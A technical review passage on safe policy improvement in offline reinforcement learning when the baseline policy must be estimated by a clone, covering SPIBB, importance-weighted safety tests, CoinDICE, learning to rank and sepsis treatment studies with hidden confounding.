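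The published search in Simão's thesis suggests that the exact values matter little within the range tested, especially for Soft-SPIBB, but a user still has to choose the range. The best settings were less cautious with less data, though a careful user might guess the opposite. Pseudo-counts explain this. If the logged states were spread evenly over the whole state space and $d_0$ = 0.2, a typical state's total pseudo-count for all nine actions together would be about 4 with 10,000 logged states and about 1.2 with 3,000. Real flights cluster along common routes, where the counts are higher, but a threshold of 3 would still make SPIBB copy the clone in much of the space.

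When the baseline is a clone, neither extreme of N∧ is a safe default. At N∧ = 0, SPIBB becomes a plain deep Q-network, and at a very high N∧ it returns the clone. On the smaller logs, each extreme failed at least 99.8% of the time.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue more optimistically that lowering the budget can always recover the old policy's performance, however poor the uncertainty estimates are. They acknowledge in a footnote that the clone may also have errors, but expect predicting actions to be easier than estimating uncertainty. Even if they are right, a budget of zero on the helicopter would return a neural clone that scores 0.4 to 0.8 points below the baseline. They also call choosing settings like the budget without access to the environment an open challenge.

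### Later tests with cloned baselines

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested their method on two small control tasks and on Atari games, using a neural clone in every test. On the small tasks they used five kinds of log, with ten random seeds for each. The version with separate budgets for training and deployment came first on nine of the ten task-and-log combinations and beat a penalty method similar to RaMDP on all ten. On Atari, with 1% of the usual data, the method scored two to four times as high as the clone.

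These results show that the approach works with images, but they provide little evidence about safety. The Atari comparison has three seeds per game and measures performance against the clone, which can be easy to beat, rather than against the policy that produced the data. On the smaller helicopter logs, Soft-SPIBB with the neural clone averaged 2.48, compared with 1.47 for the clone, but still fell below the true baseline in almost a quarter of runs.

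Sharma and colleagues compared SPIBB with a true and an estimated baseline on a grid of 100 squares. Their baseline acts optimally except in a few squares, where it takes the worst action 90% of the time. The average performance of SPIBB's worst runs dropped when they replaced the true baseline with the estimate, so the mild losses on the random finite problems do not extend to every small finite task. Sharma and colleagues report the size of the worst outcomes but not the failure rate. The helicopter remains the only continuous-state test found here that measures the failure rate with both a true and a cloned baseline.

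## Safety tests that weight logged returns by estimated probabilities

SPIBB builds caution into the new policy itself. Another approach is to compute a new policy by any method and test it on logged data before deploying it. If the policy fails the test, the old decision-makers carry on, so the clone never chooses an action. But the usual test divides by the baseline's action probabilities, and when a clone is used to estimate them, its small errors can multiply over a trajectory.

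### Testing a finished policy on held-out data

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set. They use the training set to find a single candidate policy π. Then they multiply the return of each test trajectory, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by its importance weight

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}$$

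The weight is above 1 for trajectories that the candidate would produce more often than the baseline did. With the true baseline probabilities, the expected weighted return equals the candidate's performance, even though nobody has run the candidate. If the baseline never takes some action that the candidate would take, the estimate is too low on average, which is the safe direction for an error.

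A few trajectories can have enormous weights, so Thomas and colleagues cap each weighted return at some value c. The candidate's performance is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

$$\bar Y - s_Y\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where $\bar Y$ and $s_Y$ are the mean and standard deviation of the n capped values. Capping only lowers the mean, so it cannot make the bound unsafe. The algorithm picks c using a twentieth of the test trajectories and computes the bound on the others. It returns the candidate if the bound reaches a required level, which in the experiments was an estimate of the baseline's performance. Otherwise it returns no policy.

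The split matters because testing two policies on the same data and returning whichever passes could double the chance of approving a bad one, and a policy search considers far more than two policies.

Thomas and colleagues also tried a t-test and a bootstrap, which need less data but rely on approximations. They ran repeated rounds of improvement on a small grid, on a car that must build up speed to climb a hill, and on an advertising problem based on company data. With a limit of 5%, the share of wrongly approved policies was zero on two tasks and below 0.6% on the car task. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the guarantee for repeated use. Over k rounds, the chance of approving at least one bad policy can be as high as kδ, not 2δ, so with δ = 5% it could reach 50% after ten rounds.

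All these results assume that the log records which policy produced each trajectory, and that its action probabilities are known.

### How errors in the denominator compound

If a clone underestimates the probability of every logged action by 10%, the importance weight over 20 steps is too large by a factor of 1/0.9²⁰, or about 8.2.

That is enough to pass a bad policy. Take a baseline that chooses its usual action 95% of the time at each of 20 steps, and a candidate that always chooses it. About 36% of the logged trajectories contain only the usual action. Suppose each of these returns 0.1, while the baseline's average is 0.5 because its occasional departures pay well. A clone that blurs the baseline's behavior gives the usual action a probability of 0.855. With 1,000 test trajectories and δ = 0.05, the test gives roughly these results:

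| | True probabilities | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a matching trajectory | 2.8 | 23 |
| Estimated value of the candidate | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Lower bound | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Decision against a baseline worth 0.5 | reject | approve |

More data would not help, because the bound would only tighten around 0.82. Holding out test data doesn't help either if the same clone supplies the weights for both the training and test sets. The search on the training set favors policies that rely on actions whose probability the clone underestimates, and the same underestimates inflate those policies' estimated returns on the test set. Overestimating the probabilities is safe, but it makes good candidates fail the test. If each probability is 10% too high, a 20-step weight shrinks to 15% of its correct size.

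*Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) bounds the bias that comes from estimating the baseline policy. The bound grows exponentially with the horizon, and an example shows that the bias itself can grow this fast. In the example, the baseline acts uniformly at random, the candidate always takes the same action, and the estimated baseline slightly underestimates that action's probability at every step on the path to the rewarded state.

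Averaging the importance weights reveals the error in the table. With the true probabilities, the weights average 1 if the baseline has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. Here they would average 8.2. Weighted importance sampling, which divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights, would recover the correct value of 0.1, but only because the clone inflates every nonzero weight by the same factor. The weighted estimate is also biased in small samples, so Thomas and colleagues use it to choose the candidate but not to test it.

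One could also allow for the clone's error by multiplying the lower bound by (1 − η)ᵀ, which makes it safe again if every estimated probability is at least 1 − η times the true one. For η = 0.1 and 20 steps, that factor is 0.12, so the test would reject almost every policy. For η = 0.01 it is 0.82, but estimating a probability of 0.5 with a relative standard error of 1% takes 10,000 visits to the state.

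### Why estimated probabilities can beat the true ones

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that estimated probabilities often give better evaluations than the true ones, provided they are estimated from the same trajectories used for the evaluation.

In the earlier one-state example, the baseline picks the good action (worth 1) or the bad one (worth 0) with equal probability. A log of ten decisions might contain six good ones. A candidate that chooses the good action 90% of the time is worth 0.9. With the true probabilities, each good decision has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the estimate is 1.08, more than any policy can achieve. The count-based clone gives the good action a probability of 0.6, so the weight is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and the estimate is exactly 0.9.

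The log happened to contain too many good decisions, and the clone corrects for that because it reflects what the log contains. With a single state, the baseline's probabilities drop out altogether:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i)}{\hat\pi_b(a_i)}\,r_i = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat r(a)$$

Here $\hat r(a)$ is the average logged reward of action $a$, and every action that the candidate uses must appear in the log. We know how often the candidate would choose each action, so chance variation in the baseline's choices need not affect the estimate. The estimate still varies with randomness in the rewards and transitions.

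In Hanna and colleagues' experiments on a 16-square grid, estimated probabilities reduced the mean squared error of every type of importance sampling they tried. Estimating the behavior policy from a separate set of trajectories gave worse results than using the true probabilities, especially on small logs, and only approached their accuracy as the data grew. A policy estimated this way has its own errors, which are unrelated to the chance variation in the log. Fitting the policy to both the separate trajectories and the evaluation data also gave worse results than fitting it to the evaluation data alone.

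Neural networks gave a less consistent gain. Hanna and colleagues used 400 trajectories from each of two simulated robots and repeated the experiment 200 times. With the network that best predicted held-out actions, the error fell on both robots, but the drop was not statistically significant on one.

Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, explain the effect in general. In large samples, estimating the probabilities acts like adding a model of the rewards to the estimate, which removes some of its variance. For clones that use the last k steps of history as well as the current state, the mean squared error is

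$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{Var}(\text{corrected weighted return}) + O\!\left(\frac{(k+1)\,C^{2T}R_{\max}^2}{n^{3/2}\,\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

C is the largest allowed ratio between the candidate's probability and the clone's, and ε is the smallest probability the clone may give an action. The first term is never larger than it would be with the true probabilities, and it shrinks further as k grows, even if the baseline ignores history. The second term bounds the effect of the clone's bias. It approaches zero faster than the first as n grows, but for C = 1.5 and T = 20 steps, $C^{2T}$ is about 11 million.

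Hanna and colleagues found the same tradeoff in a five-state test. Estimated policies that used the whole history brought the error to practically zero as the logs grew, but on small and medium-sized logs, only the estimated policy that ignored history gave a lower error than the true probabilities.

Zhou and colleagues' main theorem requires that the clone's model can represent the baseline exactly. An extension allows an approximation error that shrinks to zero quickly enough as the data grow. The gain also depends on the estimator, because estimating the probabilities changes nothing in large samples if the evaluation already includes a correct model of action values.

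### Lower average error does not guarantee coverage

A safety test needs coverage, meaning that the lower bound lies below the candidate policy's true value in at least 95% of logs. Both papers focus on mean squared error, which can fall while coverage gets worse.

The bound of Thomas and colleagues requires independent weighted returns whose mean does not exceed the candidate's performance. Fitting the clone (the estimated behavior policy) on the test trajectories improves accuracy, but it biases the estimate and makes every weight depend on the whole test set, so the proof no longer applies. Fitting the clone on other trajectories loses that gain in accuracy. The weighted returns are then independent given the clone, but their mean can still be wrong.

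When the log is large and the clone's model is correct, a t-test's margin should be wide enough. The test sets its margin from the spread of the weighted returns, as if the probabilities were known, and estimating the probabilities does not make the return estimate vary more. This is an inference from Zhou and colleagues' variance result, not one of their theorems, and it does not cover small logs or a clone that cannot represent the baseline.

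Hanna and colleagues' robot experiments suggest that underfitting the behavior policy is more dangerous for a safety test than overfitting it. Early in training, the network that estimated the behavior policy gave the logged actions too little probability, so the weights were too large and the candidate policy looked better than it was. Later, as the network began to overfit, the estimates of the candidate's value fell below the true value.

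Smoothing a clone can cause the same problem. Suppose a deterministic baseline chooses among four actions, and the data contain 30 visits to each state. Adding one imaginary observation per action gives the baseline's action a probability of 31/34 instead of 1. Over 20 steps, this makes the weights 6.3 times too large, and the baseline's estimated return is too large by the same factor.

### Calibration of clones

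Importance weights need accurate probabilities, not just correct predictions of the most likely action. A clone is calibrated if, for example, actions that it gives a 20% probability occur about 20% of the time. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) studied how much calibration matters, using a simulated map with five actions and 15 steps. The study made clones of varying quality by averaging the actions taken in nearby states. An average error of just 0.06 in the action probabilities could change the estimated value by more than 50% from the estimate made with the true probabilities.

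This is consistent with the gains that Hanna and colleagues found. A count-based clone on a grid can represent the baseline exactly, so its errors match the chance variation in the log and cancel it. Averaging over neighbors adds errors unrelated to that variation.

Raghu and colleagues then cloned the treatment of sepsis patients in intensive care, with 25 actions that each combine doses of two drugs. They measured the distance between each clone's probabilities and the treatment frequencies among similar patients in held-out data. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

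| Severity score | Neural network | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.213 | 0.129 |
| 5–9 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| 10–13 | 0.399 | 0.210 |
| 14–23 | 0.426 | 0.199 |

The neural network was worst for the sickest patients, who are the rarest. But the comparison favors the nearest-neighbor clone, because the reference frequencies also come from nearest neighbors.

Raghu and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they split the patients into two groups and used one group's records to estimate the other's average outcome, which they could observe directly. With a random split, the mean squared error was 2.48 with the nearest-neighbor clone and 4.04 with the network. When the groups differed in how often patients had received vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65. After they added a model of action values, the choice of clone barely mattered, but only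 because that model largely determined the estimate. Its error was low with the random split and high when the groups differed.

On the simulated helicopter, the neural clone flew better than the one based on nearby states, but a clone that acts well may still give poor importance weights. Calibrating the estimated probabilities to the recorded state also cannot correct for unrecorded factors that influenced decisions.

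### Confidence intervals without a behavior policy

One can avoid the product of probabilities altogether. Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *CoinDICE*, compute confidence intervals from transitions whose behavior policy is unknown, or which come from several unknown policies. They estimate one ratio for each state-action pair,

$$\tau(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

where $d^{\pi}$ is the candidate's occupancy, here scaled to sum to 1, and $d^{D}$ is the distribution of pairs in the data. The average of τ times the reward over the log estimates the candidate's value.

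τ can be found without a clone because occupancy must balance. The candidate's occupancy of a state-action pair equals the share from initial states plus the discounted share from other pairs. The log shows where each action led, and the candidate's own probabilities are known, so the calculation doesn't need the baseline's probabilities.

To compute the interval, the algorithm finds the lowest and highest values that the candidate could have under any slight reweighting of the logged transitions. A statistical constant, 3.84 for 95% confidence, sets how far the weights may move. As the log grows, the interval's coverage approaches 95% if the transitions are independent, the optimization has a unique solution, and the chosen features can represent the candidate's action values. A finite-sample version exists, but Dai and colleagues found it conservative and used the large-sample version in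 their experiments.

Those experiments measured coverage directly, with 200 random logs for each setting. On a two-action problem and two tasks with finite states, the intervals had close to the intended coverage and were narrower than those from importance weighting. Coverage was worse on a simulated robot arm with neural networks. The "true" value there was the median estimate from many networks trained on logged data, so the test does not count any error that the networks share.

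For safe policy improvement, such an interval could replace the importance-weighted bound. The logged returns give the baseline's performance, so the whole test could run without a clone. The log must still cover what the candidate would do, and the candidate must come from separate data. Dai and colleagues also propose choosing the policy with the highest lower bound, but using the same log for the search and the bound reintroduces the multiple-testing problem.

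The estimated ratios can be badly calibrated too. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a correction step. This step cut the average error in estimated policy values from 2.99 to 0.71 on a collection of standard control datasets, but that result does not measure coverage.

### Ranking search results from click logs

Search engines have large logs and strong reasons not to deploy a worse ranking. Each ranking is a single decision, so errors do not compound over time, but the number of possible rankings is enormous and most have a tiny probability. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, therefore weight clicks by exposure, the chance that a user looks at a document, instead of by the probability of the whole ranking. They choose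 the policy that maximizes

$$\hat U(\pi) - \sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\cdot d_2(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0)}$$

$\hat U$ is the estimated number of clicks per query, Z is the total exposure in one ranking, and N is the number of logged interactions. The divergence $d_2$ equals 1 if the new policy spreads exposure exactly as the logging policy did, and grows as the two policies' exposure differs more.

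The bound assumes that the logging policy's exposure $\rho_0$ is known, and that the chance of looking at a document depends only on its position, with known probabilities. But in the experiments, Gupta and colleagues estimate $\rho_0$ by averaging over the logged rankings. On three public datasets with simulated clicks, their method performed worse than the logging policy until the log held about 125, 350 and 400 interactions. Exposure weighting without the penalty needed roughly 1,100, 10,000 and 11,000 interactions to catch up with the logging policy. They attribute their method's remaining early losses to having to estimate the logging policy, but did not compare these results with results using the true policy.

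Estimating whole-ranking probabilities worked much worse. On one dataset with 400 interactions, a penalty based on them lowered the ranking score from 0.578 to 0.449, while the logging policy scored 0.635. Gupta and colleagues think the penalty pushed the new policy to copy the particular rankings that happened to be in the log.

This method's bound allows the new policy to be worse than the production one, although *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), which includes the method, describes it as guaranteeing a policy at least as good. Even for an unchanged policy, the penalty is $\sqrt{Z(1-\delta)/(N\delta)}$, or about 0.26 clicks per query in the simulation with 400 interactions and δ = 0.05. This is more than the difference between any two rankings in that simulation, which is at most about 0.15 clicks. The theorem also applies only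 to a policy fixed in advance, but the method uses the same clicks to search for the best policy.

A year later, *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024) extended the bound to users who click on highly ranked documents partly because they trust the search engine. The new bound requires correct values for these click biases, and it failed when simulated users preferred irrelevant documents. The paper's alternative method removes any incentive to change a document's ranking weight beyond a fixed multiple of its weight under the logging policy. With constant limits on this change, the largest losses with the same simulated users were about 10% to 20%, depending on the dataset.

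Gupta and colleagues call this second method unconditionally safe because it assumes nothing about users. But it needs the logging policy's ranking weights, which they again estimate from the log. They also recommend loosening the limits as data accumulate, which would eventually remove the protection against misleading clicks.

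## Hospital and factory records with no single recorded policy

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers built the baseline policy themselves, so they could compare the cloned policy with it. Hospital records don't allow this comparison because many clinicians made the decisions, nobody wrote down their action probabilities, and some of what they saw was never recorded. Factory logs can have similar gaps, even when a program made the decisions.

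### Sepsis treatment in intensive care

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) applies a variant of Soft-SPIBB to sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat sepsis mainly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, but the right doses for each patient are hard to determine.

The records cover 20,954 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a public database. About 14% of them died. Satija and colleagues split each stay into four-hour windows and described each window by 48 variables, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then sorted the windows into 750 groups, which serve as the states. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses. The reward at the end of the stay is 100 for survival and −100 for death, and γ is 0.99.

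A second reward discourages unusual treatments by subtracting 10 whenever the policy picks an action that appears fewer than ten times in the training data for that state. The user decides how much weight each reward gets. Whatever the weights, the new policy must do at least as well as the baseline on both rewards in every state, according to the estimated model. The algorithm also keeps Soft-SPIBB's budget ε, which limits departures from the baseline.

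The paper assumes that the baseline is available and that one policy produced all the data. A footnote cites Simão and colleagues' theorem as allowing an estimate instead. A hospital has to use an estimate, and has less data for it than one might expect from the number of patients. The clinicians' most common action in a state appears 138 times on average and makes up about half of the visits. That leaves around five visits for each of the other 24 actions, so a count-based estimate of their probabilities would typically be off by more than 40%.

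Satija and colleagues could not test the new policies on patients, so they estimated the policies' performance from held-out records, using ten random splits. Their doubly robust estimate adds an importance-weighted correction for a model's errors to the model's predicted value. The weights also depend on the cloned behavior policy, so a poor clone can distort both the new policy and its evaluation.

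The table shows some of the results. The budgets for the constrained policies come from matching the main results to an appendix that lists the scores for each ε.

| Policy | Rewards it optimizes | Budget ε | Survival score | Rare-treatment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | – | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Unconstrained | survival | none | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Constrained | survival | 0.01 | 66.1 | 13.4 |
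| Unconstrained | both | none | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Constrained | both | 10 or more | 86.8 | 2.5 |

Both constrained policies beat the clinicians on both measures, but the higher survival scores are hard to believe. Without discounting, the observed death rate would give an average score of 72.4. The clinicians scored 64.8, so discounting removes about a tenth. If every patient survived after stays of the same length, the score would be about 89. The first unconstrained policy scored 97.7, which is more than it could get even if every patient survived, unless they also left intensive care much sooner. A score of 86.8 would mean cutting the death rate from 14% to about 1.5%. Satija and colleagues warn that these estimates are only a proxy for real performance and that the policies are not ready for use.

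The score of 66.1 is more plausible because it corresponds to a drop in the death rate of less than one percentage point, but no formal guarantee supports it. Satija and colleagues fixed δ at 1 and tuned only ε, so their guarantee holds with probability at least zero. Even with a smaller δ, the bound for ε = 0.01 would allow a loss of 100 points.

They also tried a version based on the importance-weighted safety test of Thomas and colleagues. When it optimized survival alone, it scored 65.95, the same as the clinicians' score in a separate comparison. The test probably rejected every candidate and kept the clinicians' policy.

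Another check compares the recommended treatments with common practice. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressors. The unconstrained policy for survival alone recommended them in 562 of those 722 states, while the constrained policy for both rewards recommended them in only 93. Satija and colleagues credit their method for the lower number. However, the budget had almost no effect at that setting, and the unconstrained policy for both rewards scored about the same. The penalty for rare treatments probably explains most of the difference, rather than the copying of the baseline.

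### Causes of decisions that the record omits

Sorting patients into 750 groups discards information the clinicians had. Two patients in the same group can have different blood pressures, and a doctor who treats them differently for that reason will seem to choose at random. Other influences on the doctor's choice, such as how ill a patient looks, may never be recorded. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) point out in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* that most research in the field nevertheless treats the recorded observations as a complete state.

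When clinicians act on information missing from the records, a policy cloned from those records can perform worse than the clinicians, no matter how much data there is. Suppose half the patients need drug A and the other half need drug B, and the right drug earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. Clinicians can tell who needs which drug, so their average reward is 1.0. The records show the same state for every patient and contain each drug half the time, so the clone gives each drug with probability 0.5. Those probabilities match the clinicians' frequencies exactly, but the clone chooses without regard to need, so its average reward is 0.5.

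The problem is not visible in the log because every logged treatment succeeded. The estimated model therefore assigns a value of 1 to both drugs and to any policy that chooses between them. SPIBB can then do even worse than the clone. Suppose only 20% of patients need drug A, and it earns a slightly higher reward when it works because it is cheaper. The clone would score about 0.68. SPIBB would give drug A to everyone, because it always succeeded in the log and has the higher reward, and would score about 0.2.

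The finite-state theorem assumes that the recorded states and actions form a Markov decision process. This means that an action's average reward and next-state probabilities depend only on the recorded state and the action, not on who chose the action or why. That assumption fails here. In the half-and-half example, drug A earns 1 on average when clinicians choose who gets it, but 0.5 when a coin flip decides. Raising N∧ doesn't help, because the extra observations all come from the clinicians' choices.

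Hidden causes have misled medicine on a large scale. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) gives the example of hormone replacement therapy. An observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%, but researchers had to stop treatment early in the parallel randomized trial because heart disease had become dangerously common among the treated women.

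### Putting a limit on hidden influence

Kallus and Zhou's method lets the user assume that hidden causes exist but have limited influence. Let $\tilde e$ be the probability that a patient receives a treatment, given the recorded variables. This is what a clone estimates. Let e be the probability given both the recorded variables and the outcome that the patient would have under that treatment. If hidden causes are related to the outcome, e and $\tilde e$ differ. The user chooses a number Γ ≥ 1 and assumes that

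$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{e/(1-e)}{\tilde e/(1-\tilde e)} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

Γ ranges from 1, which means no hidden influence, to ∞, which puts no limit on it. If $\tilde e$ is 0.5 and Γ is 4, the true probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so its inverse, the patient's correct weight, lies between 1.25 and 5.

The algorithm normalizes the weights within each treatment group and computes a new policy's worst result relative to a baseline $\pi_0$ over all sets of weights within these limits. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result.

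Suppose the clinicians in the two-drug example choose correctly only 80% of the time. They score 0.8, and a limit of Γ = 4 is just wide enough to cover what they know. Among the patients who received drug A, 80% did well, so an ordinary estimate would value giving it to everyone at 0.8. The worst case gives the successes a weight of 1.25 and the failures a weight of 5:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 1.25}{0.8 \times 1.25 + 0.2 \times 5} = 0.5$$

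That is the true value of the policy, because only half the patients need drug A.

Kallus and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true loss relative to $\pi_0$ is no larger than its estimated worst case plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n for n patients. If $\pi_0$ is among the candidate policies, the chosen policy's estimated worst case can't be a loss, so its true loss is at most the shrinking term. The theorem requires bounded outcomes, a limited class of policies, and a true probability of at least ν for every treatment. Clinicians who never give the wrong drug violate the last condition. The shrinking term grows like 1/ν.

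The theorem also extends to estimated values of $\tilde e$, with an added term for the estimation error. The clone's sampling error generally vanishes as the data grow, but the allowance for hidden influence remains.

The guarantee compares the new policy with a baseline $\pi_0$, a fixed rule that uses only the recorded variables, such as treating nobody or following a written guideline. Clinicians who use unrecorded information don't follow any such rule. If we use their clone as $\pi_0$, the new policy in the example is only guaranteed to score at least 0.5, although the clinicians score 0.8. A user could instead compare the new policy's worst-case value with the average logged outcome, which needs no clone. In the example, that comparison would correctly reject giving everyone drug A.

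The data cannot determine Γ. Kallus and Zhou suggest calibrating it by leaving out a recorded variable, such as age, and measuring how much the treatment probabilities change. The user then has to judge whether any unrecorded variable could matter more than age.

The method also covers only one decision per patient. A typical sepsis stay involves about 14 decisions, and if the weight for each could vary by a factor of 4, the product of the weights could vary by a factor of about 270 million.

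*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) takes up the same problem for a choice between two treatments. It maximizes the worst-case gain over a baseline,

$$\max_{\pi}\;\inf_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_Q\big[Y(\pi(X)) - Y(\pi_0(X))\big]$$

where X is the recorded information, Y(·) is the outcome under a given treatment, and Q ranges over the possible distributions under the assumed limit on hidden influence. Patients whom both policies would treat in the same way contribute nothing to the difference, so hidden causes matter only where the new policy changes a decision. SPIBB has a similar preference for leaving decisions alone, but for a different reason, namely a shortage of data. Here too the baseline is a function of the recorded variables, so the gain is not measured against clinicians who know more.

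### Logs from several people

Even a complete record may combine the decisions of several people. If two doctors treat patients differently, a clone fitted to all their records blends their habits into a policy that neither doctor follows. For a count-based clone without discounting, the blend performs no worse than the doctors do on average, at least in the estimated model.

Take a log of N trajectories that all end. Let $n_0(s)$ be the number that start in state s, and n(s, a, s′) the number of times that action a in state s led to s′. Every visit to a state is either the start of a trajectory or an arrival from the previous step, so

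$$n(s') = n_0(s') + \sum_{s,a} n(s,a,s')$$

The clone's probability for an action is n(s, a)/n(s), and the estimated probability of moving to s′ is n(s, a, s′)/n(s, a). Multiplying the two gives n(s, a, s′)/n(s). Writing v(s) = n(s)/N and dividing the equation by N gives

$$v(s') = \frac{n_0(s')}{N} + \sum_{s,a} v(s)\,\hat\pi_b(a|s)\,\hat P(s'|s,a)$$

The clone's expected number of visits to each state in the estimated model must satisfy the same equation. The equation has only one solution, because every logged trajectory ends and so the clone also reaches an end from every logged state. The clone therefore visits each state n(s)/N times on average, exactly as often as the logged trajectories did. Its performance is

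$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{n(s)}{N}\cdot\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\cdot\hat r(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s,a} n(s,a)\,\hat r(s,a)$$

$\hat r(s,a)$ is the average logged reward for the pair $(s,a)$, so the right-hand side is the total logged reward divided by $N$, which is the average logged return.

The derivation makes no assumption about who chose the actions or what they knew. Comparing a clone's value in the estimated model with the average logged return can therefore expose a poor neural clone, but never a poor count-based one. In the two-drug example, both figures are 1.0 even though the count-based clone's true value is 0.5.

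If the recorded state is complete, the estimated model approaches the true environment as the log grows. The clone's true performance then approaches the doctors' average performance, so mixing their decisions does no harm in the limit. This can fail if the state is incomplete. Suppose two antibiotics work equally well and are prescribed equally often, but patients must not switch between them, and each doctor always prescribes the same one of the two. The clone continues the first day's drug on the second day if the state includes that drug, but otherwise it switches half the patients.

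The average can also be the wrong standard. If two doctors treat equal numbers of patients, and one's patients score 0.9 while the other's score 0.5, the baseline is 0.7. A new policy worth 0.75 meets the safety condition but is worse for the first doctor's patients than their current care.

### What discounting changes

With a discount factor below 1, an early decision matters more than a late one, but plain counts weight them equally. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, illustrate the difference with a single state and two actions, one that continues the trajectory and one that ends it. The baseline continues a fixed number of times and then ends the trajectory.

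Suppose the baseline continues 20 times before ending, ending gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.95. The baseline's discounted return is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. The count-based clone ends with probability 1/21 at each step, so it sometimes gets the reward much earlier, and its expected discounted return is 0.50. If the reward were −1 instead, the clone's return would be −0.50, compared with −0.36 for the baseline. More data would not change either result.

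The remedy is to weight each logged decision by how much its time step counts:

$$\hat\pi_b(a|s) = \frac{w(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} w(s,a')}, \qquad w(s,a) = \sum_{k:\,(s_k,a_k)=(s,a)} \gamma^{t_k}$$

Here $t_k$ is the time step of the k-th logged decision, and w(s, a) is the total weight of the decisions that took action a in state s. In the example, the weighted clone ends with a probability of 0.027 and scores 0.36, the same as the baseline. The identity holds exactly in a finite log only if the transition frequencies and average rewards are also weighted this way. With the sepsis study's γ of 0.99 and about 14 steps, the last decision still has weight 0.88, so plain counts should cause little bias there.

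The weighted clone works because, for any policy in a discounted problem, some policy that depends only on the current state has the same occupancy and therefore the same performance. This holds even if the original policy depends on the whole history or picks one of several doctors at random for each patient. Laroche and colleagues also prove the result for undiscounted problems in which the occupancy satisfies a finiteness condition. The discounted case is older, and *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits it to work from the 1990s onward.

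Their 2022 paper uses the result to extend Simão and colleagues' theorem to data from several doctors. It compares the clone with the policy that has the same occupancy as the doctors. This policy and the doctors perform equally well. According to the paper, the extension comes "at no cost."

That seems too optimistic, although this objection is an independent reading. The extension relies on the same doubtful steps as the original proof. SPIBB's proof also uses whole sequences of logged steps, and the log and the blended policy can have equal occupancy but produce those sequences with different probabilities. Suppose one doctor often follows a common treatment with a rare one, and another doctor uses neither. In the log, the rare treatment then follows the common one more often than it would under the blended policy, so the logged sequences aren't valid samples for the proof.

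Laroche and colleagues also exclude policies that carry memory from one trajectory to the next, such as those of doctors who learn from earlier patients. One can still average the policies used at different times, but that average may be worse than current practice, so a new policy could meet the safety condition and still be worse than what the doctors do now.

### Clones with a single peak

A table of action frequencies can represent two different habits in the same state, but many neural behavior-cloning models for continuous actions cannot, because they use a normal distribution, which has only one peak. If half the drivers in a log swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, the fitted distribution peaks at driving straight into it.

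Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Behavior Estimation from Multi-Source Data for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of mixing data from several controllers on three simulated robots. For each robot, they trained five controllers and made million-step logs from the first one, two, three, four or five of them. They ran BRAC-v, which penalizes a new policy for moving away from a single-peaked clone of the logged behavior. BRAC-v's performance, measured relative to the average of the controllers in the log, fell by about half when the number of controllers rose from one to five.

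The clone may not explain the whole drop, because CQL, which uses no clone, also got worse on the mixed logs. Mixed data can be hard to learn from for other reasons. Cai, Zhang and colleagues note in *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* that different policies cover different actions, so the best balance between copying and optimizing varies from state to state. SPIBB adjusts to this through its counts, but methods with one global setting don't.

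Zhang and Kashima's solution infers several policies from the log and assigns each trajectory to one of them. The learner then compares its new policy with the one assigned to that trajectory rather than with a blend. The method performed consistently however many controllers produced the data, and it beat BRAC-v on 10 of 12 standard datasets. One of its largest gains, from 31 to 100.5 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, came on data from a single source, so part of the improvement must come from something other than separating the sources. For each dataset, Zhang and Kashima also report the best result from five settings for the number of policies, and picking the best setting requires testing in the simulator.

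The approach assumes that each trajectory follows a single policy throughout. This assumption suits separate demonstrations better than hospital stays, during which several doctors may treat the same patient.

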